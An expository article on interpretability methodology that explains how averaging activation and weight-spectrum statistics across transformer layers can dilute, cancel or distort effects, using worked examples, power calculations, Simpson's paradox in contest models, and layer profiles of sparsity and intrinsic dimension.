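# Measuring Neural Networks Layer by Layer or as a Whole: What Averages Hide in Interpretability Research

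## Layers, activations and the ways of summarising them

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers the network computes as it processes a text are its activations. Interpretability researchers study activations and the fixed weights that produce them to find out how a network arrives at its output. A single sentence can produce millions of activations in a large model, so every study summarises them. Researchers have to choose between one number for the whole network, one for each layer, or something more detailed.

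In a hypothetical example, two networks have ten layers each, and a researcher measures how much each layer changes the activations that pass through it. In the first network, every layer scores 0.10. In the second, nine layers score 0.02 and the tenth scores 0.82. Both networks average 0.10. This average is suitable for comparing the typical amount of change per layer, but it doesn't show where the change happens, so a reader who assumes that all ten layers contribute equally would badly misjudge the second network.

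### The transformer block and the residual stream

A layer, in the sense used from here on, is one transformer block. It has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), which applies the same small network to each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds something to it, so that the whole layer turns the incoming vector h into

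h + g(h)

where g(h) is the layer's update. (Strictly, g also depends on the other tokens' vectors, because of attention.) In Pythia-410M, the 24-layer open model that Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, used for their experiments, both parts take the same h as input, and the update is simply the attention term plus the MLP term. In many other models the two parts work in sequence, and the MLP receives the vector after attention has already added its share.

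*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It describes a layer as "reading" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writing" to the stream when it adds its result back. The stream does no processing itself. At any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, so what layer 3 wrote is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancelled it.

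The activations after layer 20 contain the accumulated updates of twenty layers. Layer 20's own update is only the difference between the vector going in and the vector coming out. Some studies measure the accumulated activations and others measure the update, and the two can behave quite differently across depth.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that if someone adds a vector v to the residual stream after one layer, the final state is not the old final state plus v. Every later layer receives a different input and, because the MLPs and normalisation steps are nonlinear, adds something different. The layers' updates add up within one run of the network, but the effects of changing them don't necessarily add up. This is one reason why layers can have joint effects that can't be seen by studying any single layer.

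The word "layer" can be misleading. *GatePrune* (2025) uses "block" for the whole unit and "layer" for an attention or MLP part alone, so a paper that follows this usage and reports removing eight layers may have removed only eight half-blocks.

### Units smaller than a layer

A layer is only one of the things a researcher can measure. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) go through the candidates from coarse to fine in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Pythia-410M, for example, has 24 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part, for a total of 48 parts. Each attention part consists of 16 attention heads, which run in parallel and draw on other tokens according to their own patterns. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add together, so researchers can treat all 384 heads as separate contributors. Neurons are smaller still, each being a single number in an activation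 vector. The MLP parts alone hold roughly 98,000 of them if they have the usual four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream.

Neurons are attractive units of analysis because they are small and easy to list, but many respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that nobody could sensibly label because it responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons. This works provided that only a few concepts are active at once. A learned feature is such a direction, a weighted sum of neurons. The weights are not part of the network, so researchers have to learn them separately, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each activation vector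 from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions.

Finer units take more work to study and require more assumptions. There are few enough layers that even a slow method can cover all of them, but knowing that some information sits in layer 12 does not explain how the layer encodes or uses it. Features are often easier to name, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that they do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity. It treats features, circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) and whole populations of neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter and holds that a wrong assumption about the basic units makes the analysis fail. Its example is a neuron-by-neuron study of a network that stores information in directions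 across neurons, and the strict view is convincing in that case. It is less obvious for layers, because a number computed on a layer remains true of that layer even when the mechanism of interest is much smaller, though it may not be informative about that mechanism.

### The averages inside a published number

The most detailed layer statistic (such as the amount of change in the invented case) describes one layer, one token, one input and one model. Published figures are rarely that detailed and can average over all four.

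The visible average is the one over layers, which combines the ten layer scores into a network-level average of 0.10. It can be a plain mean or a weighted mean in which larger layers count for more.

Detail about individual tokens is usually lost earlier, often in the definition of the statistic. A researcher can measure every token and average the results, or merge the tokens' vectors into one vector and measure that. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) uses the second method, pooling the tokens of each example before taking any measurements.

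A study may also average over inputs, such as the sentences in one test set or in several test sets for different tasks. It may average over models, or over checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Layer numbers don't correspond between models of different depths, so comparisons between them often use relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers.

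A layer profile, the sequence of values from the first layer to the last, removes only the averaging over layers. Each value is normally still pooled across tokens and inputs, and sometimes across tasks and models. In the invented case, the tenth layer's value of 0.82 could mean that the layer changes every token by 0.82, or that it changes 82 tokens in a hundred by 1 and leaves the other 18 unchanged. Nishikawa and colleagues criticise layer-wise work in general on these grounds, arguing that averages over layers, tokens or inputs can hide tokens that behave differently within the same layer.

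The result also depends on whether a statistic is averaged over models or computed once on their pooled data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar different language models' outputs are, makes this distinction for effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a set of points spreads. Suppose two models' points share a centre and spread equally far along perpendicular lines, one for each model. Each model has an effective rank of 1, so the mean is 1, but the effective rank of the pooled points is 2.

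### The measuring tools

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of the stream is the size of the accumulated state, and the norm of g(h) is the size of one layer's update.

The cosine score ignores length and looks at direction. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced it under the name Block Influence, as a cheap estimate of how important a layer is:

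cosine score = 1 − average of cos(h, h + g(h))

The cosine score is 0 when the vector leaves the layer pointing in the same direction as when it entered, and it grows as the layer turns the vector further. The formula averages over tokens and inputs, so a profile of cosine scores is pooled by definition. The score ignores changes in length, so a layer that doubles the vector without turning it scores 0, the same as a layer that does nothing. Men and colleagues compare the score with a relative magnitude, the size of the update divided by the size of the output, which would be 0.5 for the doubling layer.

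Effective rank describes a cloud of points, for example the activations of many tokens at one layer. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it as a real-valued extension of the ordinary rank of a matrix, which can only be a whole number. The researcher finds how strongly the cloud extends along each of its perpendicular directions, converts these strengths into shares p that sum to 1, and computes

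effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The result is 1 if the cloud lies along one line and d if it spreads equally in d directions. Papers differ in which values they convert into shares. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses singular values, which are proportional to the spread, and averages the result over batches of data. The Hivemind study uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the spread squared. For a centred cloud three times as wide in one direction as in the other, singular values give about 1.75 and eigenvalues about 1.38. Comparing effective ranks from two papers therefore requires checking which values each paper used.

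CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures how similar two sets of activations are, whether they come from two layers or from two different networks. The same inputs have to go through both. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the idea of comparing inputs with each other first. For each set of activations one draws up a table of how similar every pair of inputs looks, and then compares the two tables. With X and Y as the two sets (one row per input, columns centred on zero) and ‖·‖ as the matrix version of the norm, the common linear form is

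CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a set of activations or rescaling it uniformly does not change the value, and the two sets can have different numbers of neurons.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Mueller and colleagues warn that activations often correlate with a concept without affecting the network's behaviour.

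For causes one has to interfere. Layer removal runs the network with one layer skipped, so that h passes through unchanged. As *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) spells out, this deletes the layer's contribution at every token at once. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) scores the damage as

loss without the layer − loss of the full network

where the loss is the network's error on a set of data. The price is one run for each layer plus one for the intact network, against a single run for all the cosine scores together.

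Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second to confirm that it answers Rome. The researcher then runs the second prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The replaced activation can be the whole residual stream at one layer and token, or that of a single head, neuron or feature.

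Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching detects only what differs between the prompts, so it misses components that handle what the prompts share, such as being in English. They also stress that the direction of patching matters. Copying an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can pick out different components.

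The tools also differ in how far a researcher can break down their results. Norms and cosines can be computed for a single token, and a patching effect for a single pair of prompts, so researchers can choose whether to average them. Effective rank and CKA describe sets of points, so they always involve pooling, and all a researcher can do is choose the set carefully.

### The whole network, each layer, or neither

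Researchers summarise these measurements in three ways. One is to report a single number for the whole network. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) aims to predict how much accuracy a language model will lose under compression before anyone runs the experiment. Xu computes the stable rank of each weight matrix, another measure of how many directions matter, defined as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Xu then averages these ranks, weighted by the number of parameters, and describes the weighting as an empirical choice made after trying a plain mean, a geometric mean and a maximum. A single number suits this purpose because the loss of accuracy is also a property of the whole model. The number does not have to be an average. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization*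 (2025) reduces most of a network's matrices to one common rank and measures how performance changes with that rank.

The second answer is to report a value for every layer. Jiang and colleagues compute three kinds of layer statistic and keep the sequences separate, because quite different events inside a network can produce similar values of aggregate similarity. However, they reduce each sequence to one number per model when choosing between models, and keep the scores layer by layer when choosing which layers to delete.

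The third view is that the layer is the wrong unit. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. A layer may be too large, because it does many things at once, and too small, because some representations seem to extend over several layers. Learned features address the first problem. Crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that can rebuild the activations of many layers together, try to address the second. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionaries rebuild activations imperfectly and that the features they contain depend on the data used to train them.

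Nishikawa and colleagues take a middle approach, splitting each layer into its attention and MLP parts but still following the computation from layer to layer. Mueller and colleagues would also keep whole layers, mainly as a coarse first search for where to use the more demanding tools.

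## What averaging across layers keeps and loses

A network-level average keeps the total of the layer values but loses how that total is distributed across layers. It is therefore poor at finding a change in one layer, but it is often the only way to detect a small change spread across many layers.

### Dilution, cancellation and unequal scale

If fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes a layer statistic by 32% in one layer of a 32-layer model and leaves the other 31 alone, the mean change is 1%, the same as if every layer had changed by 1%. In general, a change of size d in k of L layers changes the mean by kd/L, so the mean depends on the model's depth. The same 32% change in one layer gives a mean of 2.7% in a 12-layer model and 0.33% in a 96-layer one, and a reader comparing the two could easily conclude that the deeper model had changed less. Reporting the standard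 deviation across layers alongside the mean removes much of this ambiguity. In the 32-layer example, it is about 5.6 percentage points when only one layer changes and zero when every layer changes by 1%.

Opposite changes cancel in an average across layers. If 16 layers rise by 5% and 16 fall by 5%, the mean change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes gives 5%, but it also stops random measurement errors from cancelling. If each layer's measurement has normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the mean signed error shrinks towards zero as the number of layers grows, while the mean absolute error settles at about 0.8s. A mean absolute change therefore needs a baseline, such as the mean absolute difference between two measurements of an unchanged model.

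Layers can also differ greatly in scale, and then the largest ones dominate a raw mean. Residual-stream norms are the obvious case. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. If that rate held from the first layer to the last, the share of the raw mean that comes from the last quarter of the layers would be

(1.045⁴⁸ − 1.045³⁶) / (1.045⁴⁸ − 1) ≈ 0.47

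The last 12 layers account for 47% of the average, and the first 12 account for about 10%. A 10% change in the norm after layer 48 changes the average about eight times as much as a 10% change after layer 1.

Norms grow with depth in other models too. For this reason, *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) describes each layer's activations with a separate distribution. The faster norms grow, the more the later layers dominate a raw mean. In a hypothetical 36-layer model whose norm grew by a third at every layer, the last nine layers would supply 92% of the raw mean, so it would mostly describe those layers rather than the whole network.

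*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why the residual stream's norm grows. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the stream after L layers is L, so its length is roughly √L. To overwrite what is already there, the next layer has to write a vector of about that length, which makes the stream longer for the layers that follow.

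The growth also depends on how a model normalises its activations. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes a method that shrinks what each layer reads and amplifies what it writes. With this method, the stream in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the common "Pre-Norm" design ended with 4 times the variance of the unmodified model and 14 times that of a model using LayerNorm Scaling, which is meant to restrain the growth. A factor of 14 in variance is a factor of about 3.7 in typical size, so raw averages from two such models could differ severalfold without indicating much about what their layers compute.

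One remedy is to divide the norm of each layer's update by the norm of the residual stream it is added to. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) does this for Llama 3.1 70B and finds that the relative contributions drop sharply near the middle and stay low until the last few layers. The later layers would dominate a raw mean of stream norms, but they mostly make small changes relative to the stream's size. Another remedy is to average the logarithms of the norms, so that equal proportional changes count equally at any depth.

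A single layer can still stand out under either remedy. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines a Qwen model that combines ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers, a variant that needs less computation. The model's first layer is linear and has a norm change of 1.98. Without it, the linear layers average 0.50 and the attention layers 0.59. If there are n linear layers in total, including the first raises their mean by 1.48/n, which would close the gap between the two types if n were 16. The comparison therefore depends on whether the first layer is included, and readers need to know if it is.

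### When the average detects more

These examples all treat the layer values as exact. Real measurements vary with the choice of inputs and, when a study compares training runs, with the random seed. The main advantage of averaging is that it reduces this noise.

Let an effect of size d be present in k of L layers, and let each layer's measurement carry independent noise with standard deviation s. The effect contributes kd/L to the mean. The noise in the mean has standard deviation s/√L. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio

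z = kd / (s√L)

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires z above 1.645. For L = 32 this means that kd/s has to exceed about 9.3.

Testing each layer separately avoids dilution but gives a researcher 32 chances to mistake noise for an effect. The usual safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each layer then has to pass at the 0.16% level, which requires d/s above about 2.95.

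If the effect in each affected layer is four times the noise (d/s = 4), one affected layer is enough for the layer-by-layer test, while the mean needs three. If the effect only equals the noise (d/s = 1), the mean needs ten affected layers, and the layer-by-layer test will usually fail even when there are ten. These thresholds mark where the expected signal reaches the required level, and at exactly that point a test on the mean succeeds half the time. The chances of detection are:

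| Effect relative to noise (d/s) | Affected layers out of 32 | Test on the mean | At least one affected layer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 17% | 85% |
| 4 | 3 | 68% | over 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 32 | over 99% | 56% |

Averaging works best in the last row, where every layer has changed. A test on the mean almost always detects the change, while the layer-by-layer test misses it nearly half the time. When the layer-by-layer test does detect such a weak effect, it typically flags one or two layers, so a reader may mistake a change throughout the network for a local one.

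Greater depth favours the layer-by-layer test if the number of affected layers, k, stays fixed. Going from 32 layers to 96 raises the corrected threshold for a single layer only from 2.95 to about 3.28, but it raises the kd/s needed to detect the effect in the mean from 9.3 to 16.1. If the effect occupies a fixed fraction of the layers, k grows with L, and the mean becomes more sensitive in deeper models.

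The assumption of independent noise is doubtful for transformers. Layers process the same inputs, and each receives a stream that already contains the random variation of the layers before it. If every pair of layers has noise correlation ρ, the formula becomes

z = kd / (s√(L(1 + (L − 1)ρ)))

Even a modest correlation between the layers' errors makes an effect much harder to detect in the mean. With 32 layers and ρ = 0.1, detection requires kd/s of about 18.8, compared with 9.3 for uncorrelated errors. An effect with d/s = 1 therefore has to be present in at least 19 layers, or in at least 30 if ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 1, all layers share the same error and averaging removes none of it.

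The Bonferroni threshold remains valid when layers are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary because the 32 tests are not independent. Permutation tests, which shuffle the data to estimate what noise alone produces, can set a better threshold. Shared noise can even make a local effect easier to find, because subtracting the average of the other layers from one layer's value removes the noise they share. If every pair of layers is equally correlated, this subtraction cuts the noise to roughly s√(1 − ρ). It would also remove an effect that was equal in every layer.

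Weighting all layers equally is also a choice. If the effect and the noise vary from layer to layer, and the noise is independent across layers, the most sensitive weighted mean gives each layer a weight proportional to its effect divided by its noise variance. Researchers don't know the effects in advance, so in practice any choice of weights is a guess about which layers will show the effect most clearly.

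### Simpson's paradox and the contest models

Researchers can also blame averaging over layers for an error that arises elsewhere. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed about 150 image classifiers from a contest on predicting how accurate trained networks would be on new data. Each layer in these classifiers is a convolutional or fully connected layer with its own weights, not a transformer block.

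Their main statistic describes the shape of a weight matrix's spectrum. For each matrix W they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, and fitted a power law to the upper tail of the histogram, where the number of eigenvalues near λ falls off as λ^(−α). A small exponent α means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far larger than the rest. According to their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training builds correlations into the weights, and better models should have smaller α. They averaged α over each network's layers, leaving out any layer with α of 8 or more. (This rule is itself a choice of weights, with zero for the excluded layers.)

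The paradox appears in the second of the contest's two tasks, which has 54 networks in four groups. The networks in a group have the same depth but differ in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. All comparisons are between whole networks, never between early and late layers. The table gives Kendall's τ between each layer-averaged statistic and test accuracy. It is based on whether the two order each pair of networks the same way, and it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

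| Group | Layers per network | Mean α | Mean log of largest eigenvalue | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2xx | 13 | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.75 |
| 9xx | 10 | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10xx | 10 | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| 6xx | 7 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

The theory predicts that mean α falls as accuracy rises, and it does in every group. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, mean α rose with accuracy. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

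Invented numbers show how this can happen. Three 7-layer networks have mean α of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 and accuracies of 82%, 81% and 80%. Three 13-layer networks have mean α of 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0 and accuracies of 92%, 91% and 90%. Within each depth, lower α goes with higher accuracy, but across all six networks the trend reverses because the deeper networks have higher α and higher accuracy.

The reversal comes from pooling networks of different depths, and measuring α layer by layer would not prevent it. A researcher who measured α only in the fifth layer could get the same reversal by pooling those values across networks of different depths. Comparing networks of equal depth or adjusting for depth statistically avoids the problem.

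Both trends are real, and which one to use depends on the decision. Choosing a dropout rate for a 13-layer network requires the trend among networks of that depth. The pooled trend may be more useful for choosing among finished networks of various depths. Martin and Mahoney point out that the correlations alone cannot show which trend is misleading about causes.

### AlphaHat as a choice of weights

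The mean log of the largest eigenvalue, which measures the scale of the weights, reverses in the opposite direction. It rises with accuracy within the groups (barely at all in the 13-layer one) and falls when they are pooled. AlphaHat combines the two statistics:

AlphaHat = (1/L) Σ α_l log₁₀ λ_l

where λ_l is the largest eigenvalue for layer l. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, had already used this average of α, with more weight on "bigger" layers, to compare hundreds of published models. Larger here means a larger top eigenvalue, which need not mean more parameters.

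In a two-layer network with exponents α of 2 and 4 and largest eigenvalues of 100 and 10, the plain mean of α is 3 and AlphaHat is (2×2 + 4×1)/2 = 4. Swapping the two eigenvalues leaves the plain mean at 3 but raises AlphaHat to 5. AlphaHat's weights don't sum to 1, so it is not on the same scale as α. Multiplying every weight matrix by 10 leaves each α unchanged but adds twice the mean α to AlphaHat. If a layer's largest eigenvalue is below 1, its weight in AlphaHat is negative.

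AlphaHat removes the reversal in the second contest task, but it is not a general fix, because it does worse than the plain mean of α in the first. In the first task, the plain mean has an average τ of −0.41 across the groups, which is in the predicted direction. AlphaHat averages 0.11 and reaches 0.70 in the wrong direction in one group. Martin and Mahoney suspect that many of the first task's networks were overtrained, meaning that better performance on the training data came with worse performance on new data.

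This fits Martin and colleagues' proposal to use AlphaHat to rank well-trained models within one family and the plain mean of α to separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones. AlphaHat ranked the five ResNet models perfectly by accuracy, and the four DenseNets too, although a random ordering of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. On a larger series of 19 ResNets, AlphaHat's rank correlation was 0.89 in magnitude, compared with 0.79 for the two unweighted norm averages. *SETOL* (2025), a later theoretical account of the same family of metrics, describes AlphaHat as an adjustment for scale anomalies that can push α below 2.

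### Later tests of spectral averages

These findings are now five or six years old, and they hold up less well on newer model weights. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-authored, repeated the comparison using Spearman's rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy. On the older weights, AlphaHat's correlation was −0.87 across three pooled families, close to the original result. On the weights that the public library torchvision offered in May 2026, the pooled correlation was +0.53. Part of this shift could be another effect of pooling, because the second pool contains different families, but the correlation for the ResNets alone also weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that heavy optimisation may have over-regularised the newer weights.

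The proposed replacement uses only the final layer. In its simplest form, it measures how unequal the eigenvalues of the final weight matrix are by comparing their arithmetic and geometric means. Negative values are in the predicted direction, and the measure reached −0.71 on the newer pool. It also reached −0.66 and −0.77 in two small samples, of six Pythia language models and six Qwen3.5 models respectively. It failed on vision transformers and on networks that use dropout just before the final layer. One well-chosen layer can evidently do better than an average over all of them, but the right layer, or the right statistic for it, seems to depend on the architecture.

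Wilson and colleagues also computed the measure at every layer of the Pythia models during training. In Pythia-12B, the measure for the attention matrices that determine which tokens to draw on correlated strongly with model quality, but in the wrong direction at most layers. For the dense matrices, it generally correlated well in the right direction, so averaging over both would weaken each signal. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports a similar divide in α itself. The query and key matrices in attention consistently have heavier tails than the MLP matrices, so even an average within one transformer block combines dissimilar matrices.

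Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) go further in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* and argue that neither a layer's α nor the average over layers has any causal connection with performance. They rely on an earlier finding that some layers of a trained network are robust, meaning that replacing their weights with random or initial values reduces accuracy only slightly. If α measured a layer's contribution to quality, it should stay nearly constant when a robust layer's weights are replaced.

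A layer's α did not reliably track the network's performance in re-randomisation tests. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, re-randomising one layer at a time, ten times each, often barely changed performance, but α scattered widely, mostly outside the range of 2 to 6 that supporters of the theory associate with good training. The rank correlations between α and performance were −0.04 and −0.13. In ResNet34, many re-randomised layers had α in the good range even though the network's accuracy was close to chance.

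Mason-Williams and colleagues studied the average in a separate experiment, training small networks on handwritten digits while holding α in every layer at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20. The three sets performed about equally well. The networks at 18–20 reached 90% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training, and the researchers attribute the shortfall to fixing the singular values at all. They also found that a network's average α after training correlates with its average before training, so standard initialisation may account for part of the clustering between 2 and 6.

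This is strong evidence against using α to certify that a layer or a network is healthy. It is weaker evidence against using α as a rough guide to quality within a group of models trained in similar ways, because a statistic that doesn't cause quality can still correlate with it there. But the group has to be narrow, as the change in the ResNet results shows.

Counting the layers in the good range has the same problem as averaging them. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares standard transformers with versions that replace the normalisation step with a function that bounds the activations. In one comparison, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had α below 6, against 63.6% for the standard model, yet its loss on held-out text was 27.9% worse. Supporters of the theory now acknowledge this limitation in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which cautions that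 α near 2 often accompanies the best performance but does not guarantee it.

Some uses of α depend on keeping the layers separate. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses each layer's α to set its learning rate during training, and reports better language models and convergence up to 1.5 times faster. For this purpose, α only has to help adjust the training of one layer relative to another; it doesn't have to predict the finished model's quality. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) uses rank correlation to compare how α varies across the layers of different models. It finds that models fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base still resemble one another, even after quite different fine-tuning. Two unrelated models could easily have the same average α, but they are much less likely to have the same pattern of rises and falls from layer to layer.

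## Layer-by-layer measurements of activations in trained models

Passive measurement is the easiest way to get a layer profile. A researcher runs a trained model on a set of texts, records the activations and computes a statistic at each layer, without training probes or altering the run. The profiles are rarely flat. For some statistics, the largest value at any layer is several times the smallest, and the network-level average can be a value that hardly any layer has.

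### Activation sparsity

Some MLPs use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of their neurons output exactly zero for any given token. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured the share of active neurons, those with nonzero outputs, in a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per MLP. They counted the neurons active on a single token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

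| Layer | In use per token | Per sequence | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |
| Average | 5.0% | 50.9% | 69.7% |

The batch average of 69.7% is close to the values for the third and fourth layers but far from those for the first and last. The ranking of the layers also depends on how much text the count covers. The last layer has fewer active neurons than the first on a single token, but seven times as many over a batch. This is because the same small group of neurons is repeatedly active in the first layer. Among neurons active at least once in a sequence, the median neuron is active on 13.5% of the tokens in the first layer, compared with 0.6% in the last.

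Wild and Anderson also trained the model with other learning rates. The batch averages were almost identical at 0.003 and 0.005, 69.7% and 69.9%, but the first layer's use rose from 13.3% to 19.9% and the last layer's fell from 95.6% to 88.1%. Anyone comparing only the averages would have concluded that the learning rate made no difference.

Activity also varies across layers in larger models. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero. On average, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each MLP were active per token. The first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the first half of the network. Wild and Anderson's per-token figures also peak before the end, but their least active layers are the last two, so which layers are least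 active may depend on the model or on the penalty. A layer's mean activity almost perfectly predicted how much Cetin and colleagues could speed it up. However, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the layer's mean number.

A single sparsity figure for the whole network can be enough for planning memory use. *BitSparse* (2026) reports a mean sparsity of 92.73% for the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model, and the least sparse of 256 batches averaged 91.76%. This is good evidence that sparsity is stable across inputs, but some layers could still be much less sparse than others. Many current models don't use ReLU and have few exact zeros. For these, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* sets small activations to zero and looks for the highest sparsity that preserves 99% of performance. It applies the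 same threshold rule to every layer and reports the average sparsity. That average measures how much sparsity the whole network tolerates, and a particular layer's tolerance could be quite different.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, even if the points lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective rank of 2. A common estimator, TwoNN, takes the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour and divides it by the distance to its nearest. If the points are about equally dense within each small region of a d-dimensional surface, then

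P(ratio > μ) = μ^(−d)

Half of the points on a line have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In five dimensions only about 3% do, so ratios of the two distances close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images, after averaging the token vectors of each sequence into one point. In the ESM-2 protein models, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for the models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to a plateau of 5 to 7 and rose again near the output. If the first third of the largest model averaged 20 and the rest averaged 6, the network-level average would be about 11, well above the plateau and well below the peak. The average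 would also tend to rise with model size, even though the plateau stays the same.

A protein's nearest neighbours changed most around the peak in dimension. In roughly the first 40% of layers, only about half of them stayed the same from one layer to the next, compared with more than 90% on the plateau of the larger models. Dimension varied less across the layers of the image models. It peaked at 25 to 32, fell to about 22, and in the two larger models rose to a second, shallower peak. Valeriani and colleagues found that information about protein families and image classes was easiest to recover after the first peak, where the dimension is low, so the dimension profile can help find useful layers without labelled data.

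Later studies found a similar rise and fall in language models. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports a peak that is absent in untrained models and much smaller on random text, so the architecture alone can't produce it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose residual streams have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. The peak's height hardly varied between these models, whereas it grew with size in the protein models. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the profiles of models at two scales closely match when plotted against relative depth. The general shape is therefore well supported, but what determines the peak's height is less clear.

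The later part of the profile also depends on whether a model learns a task from examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compares the two methods in models including Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The profiles match in the early layers but differ from the middle onwards, so averaging over all layers would understate the difference. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) instead summarises a model by its layers between 40% and 60% of the way through. In ESM-2, those layers would fall on the plateau and miss the peak.

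### Middle layers, last layers and architecture

People who need an embedding, a single vector that represents a text for search or classification, usually take it from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that read text left to right; BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16% across models, and the best layer was often near the middle. Finding the best layer requires scoring each one, since neither the last layer's score nor the mean over layers identifies it.

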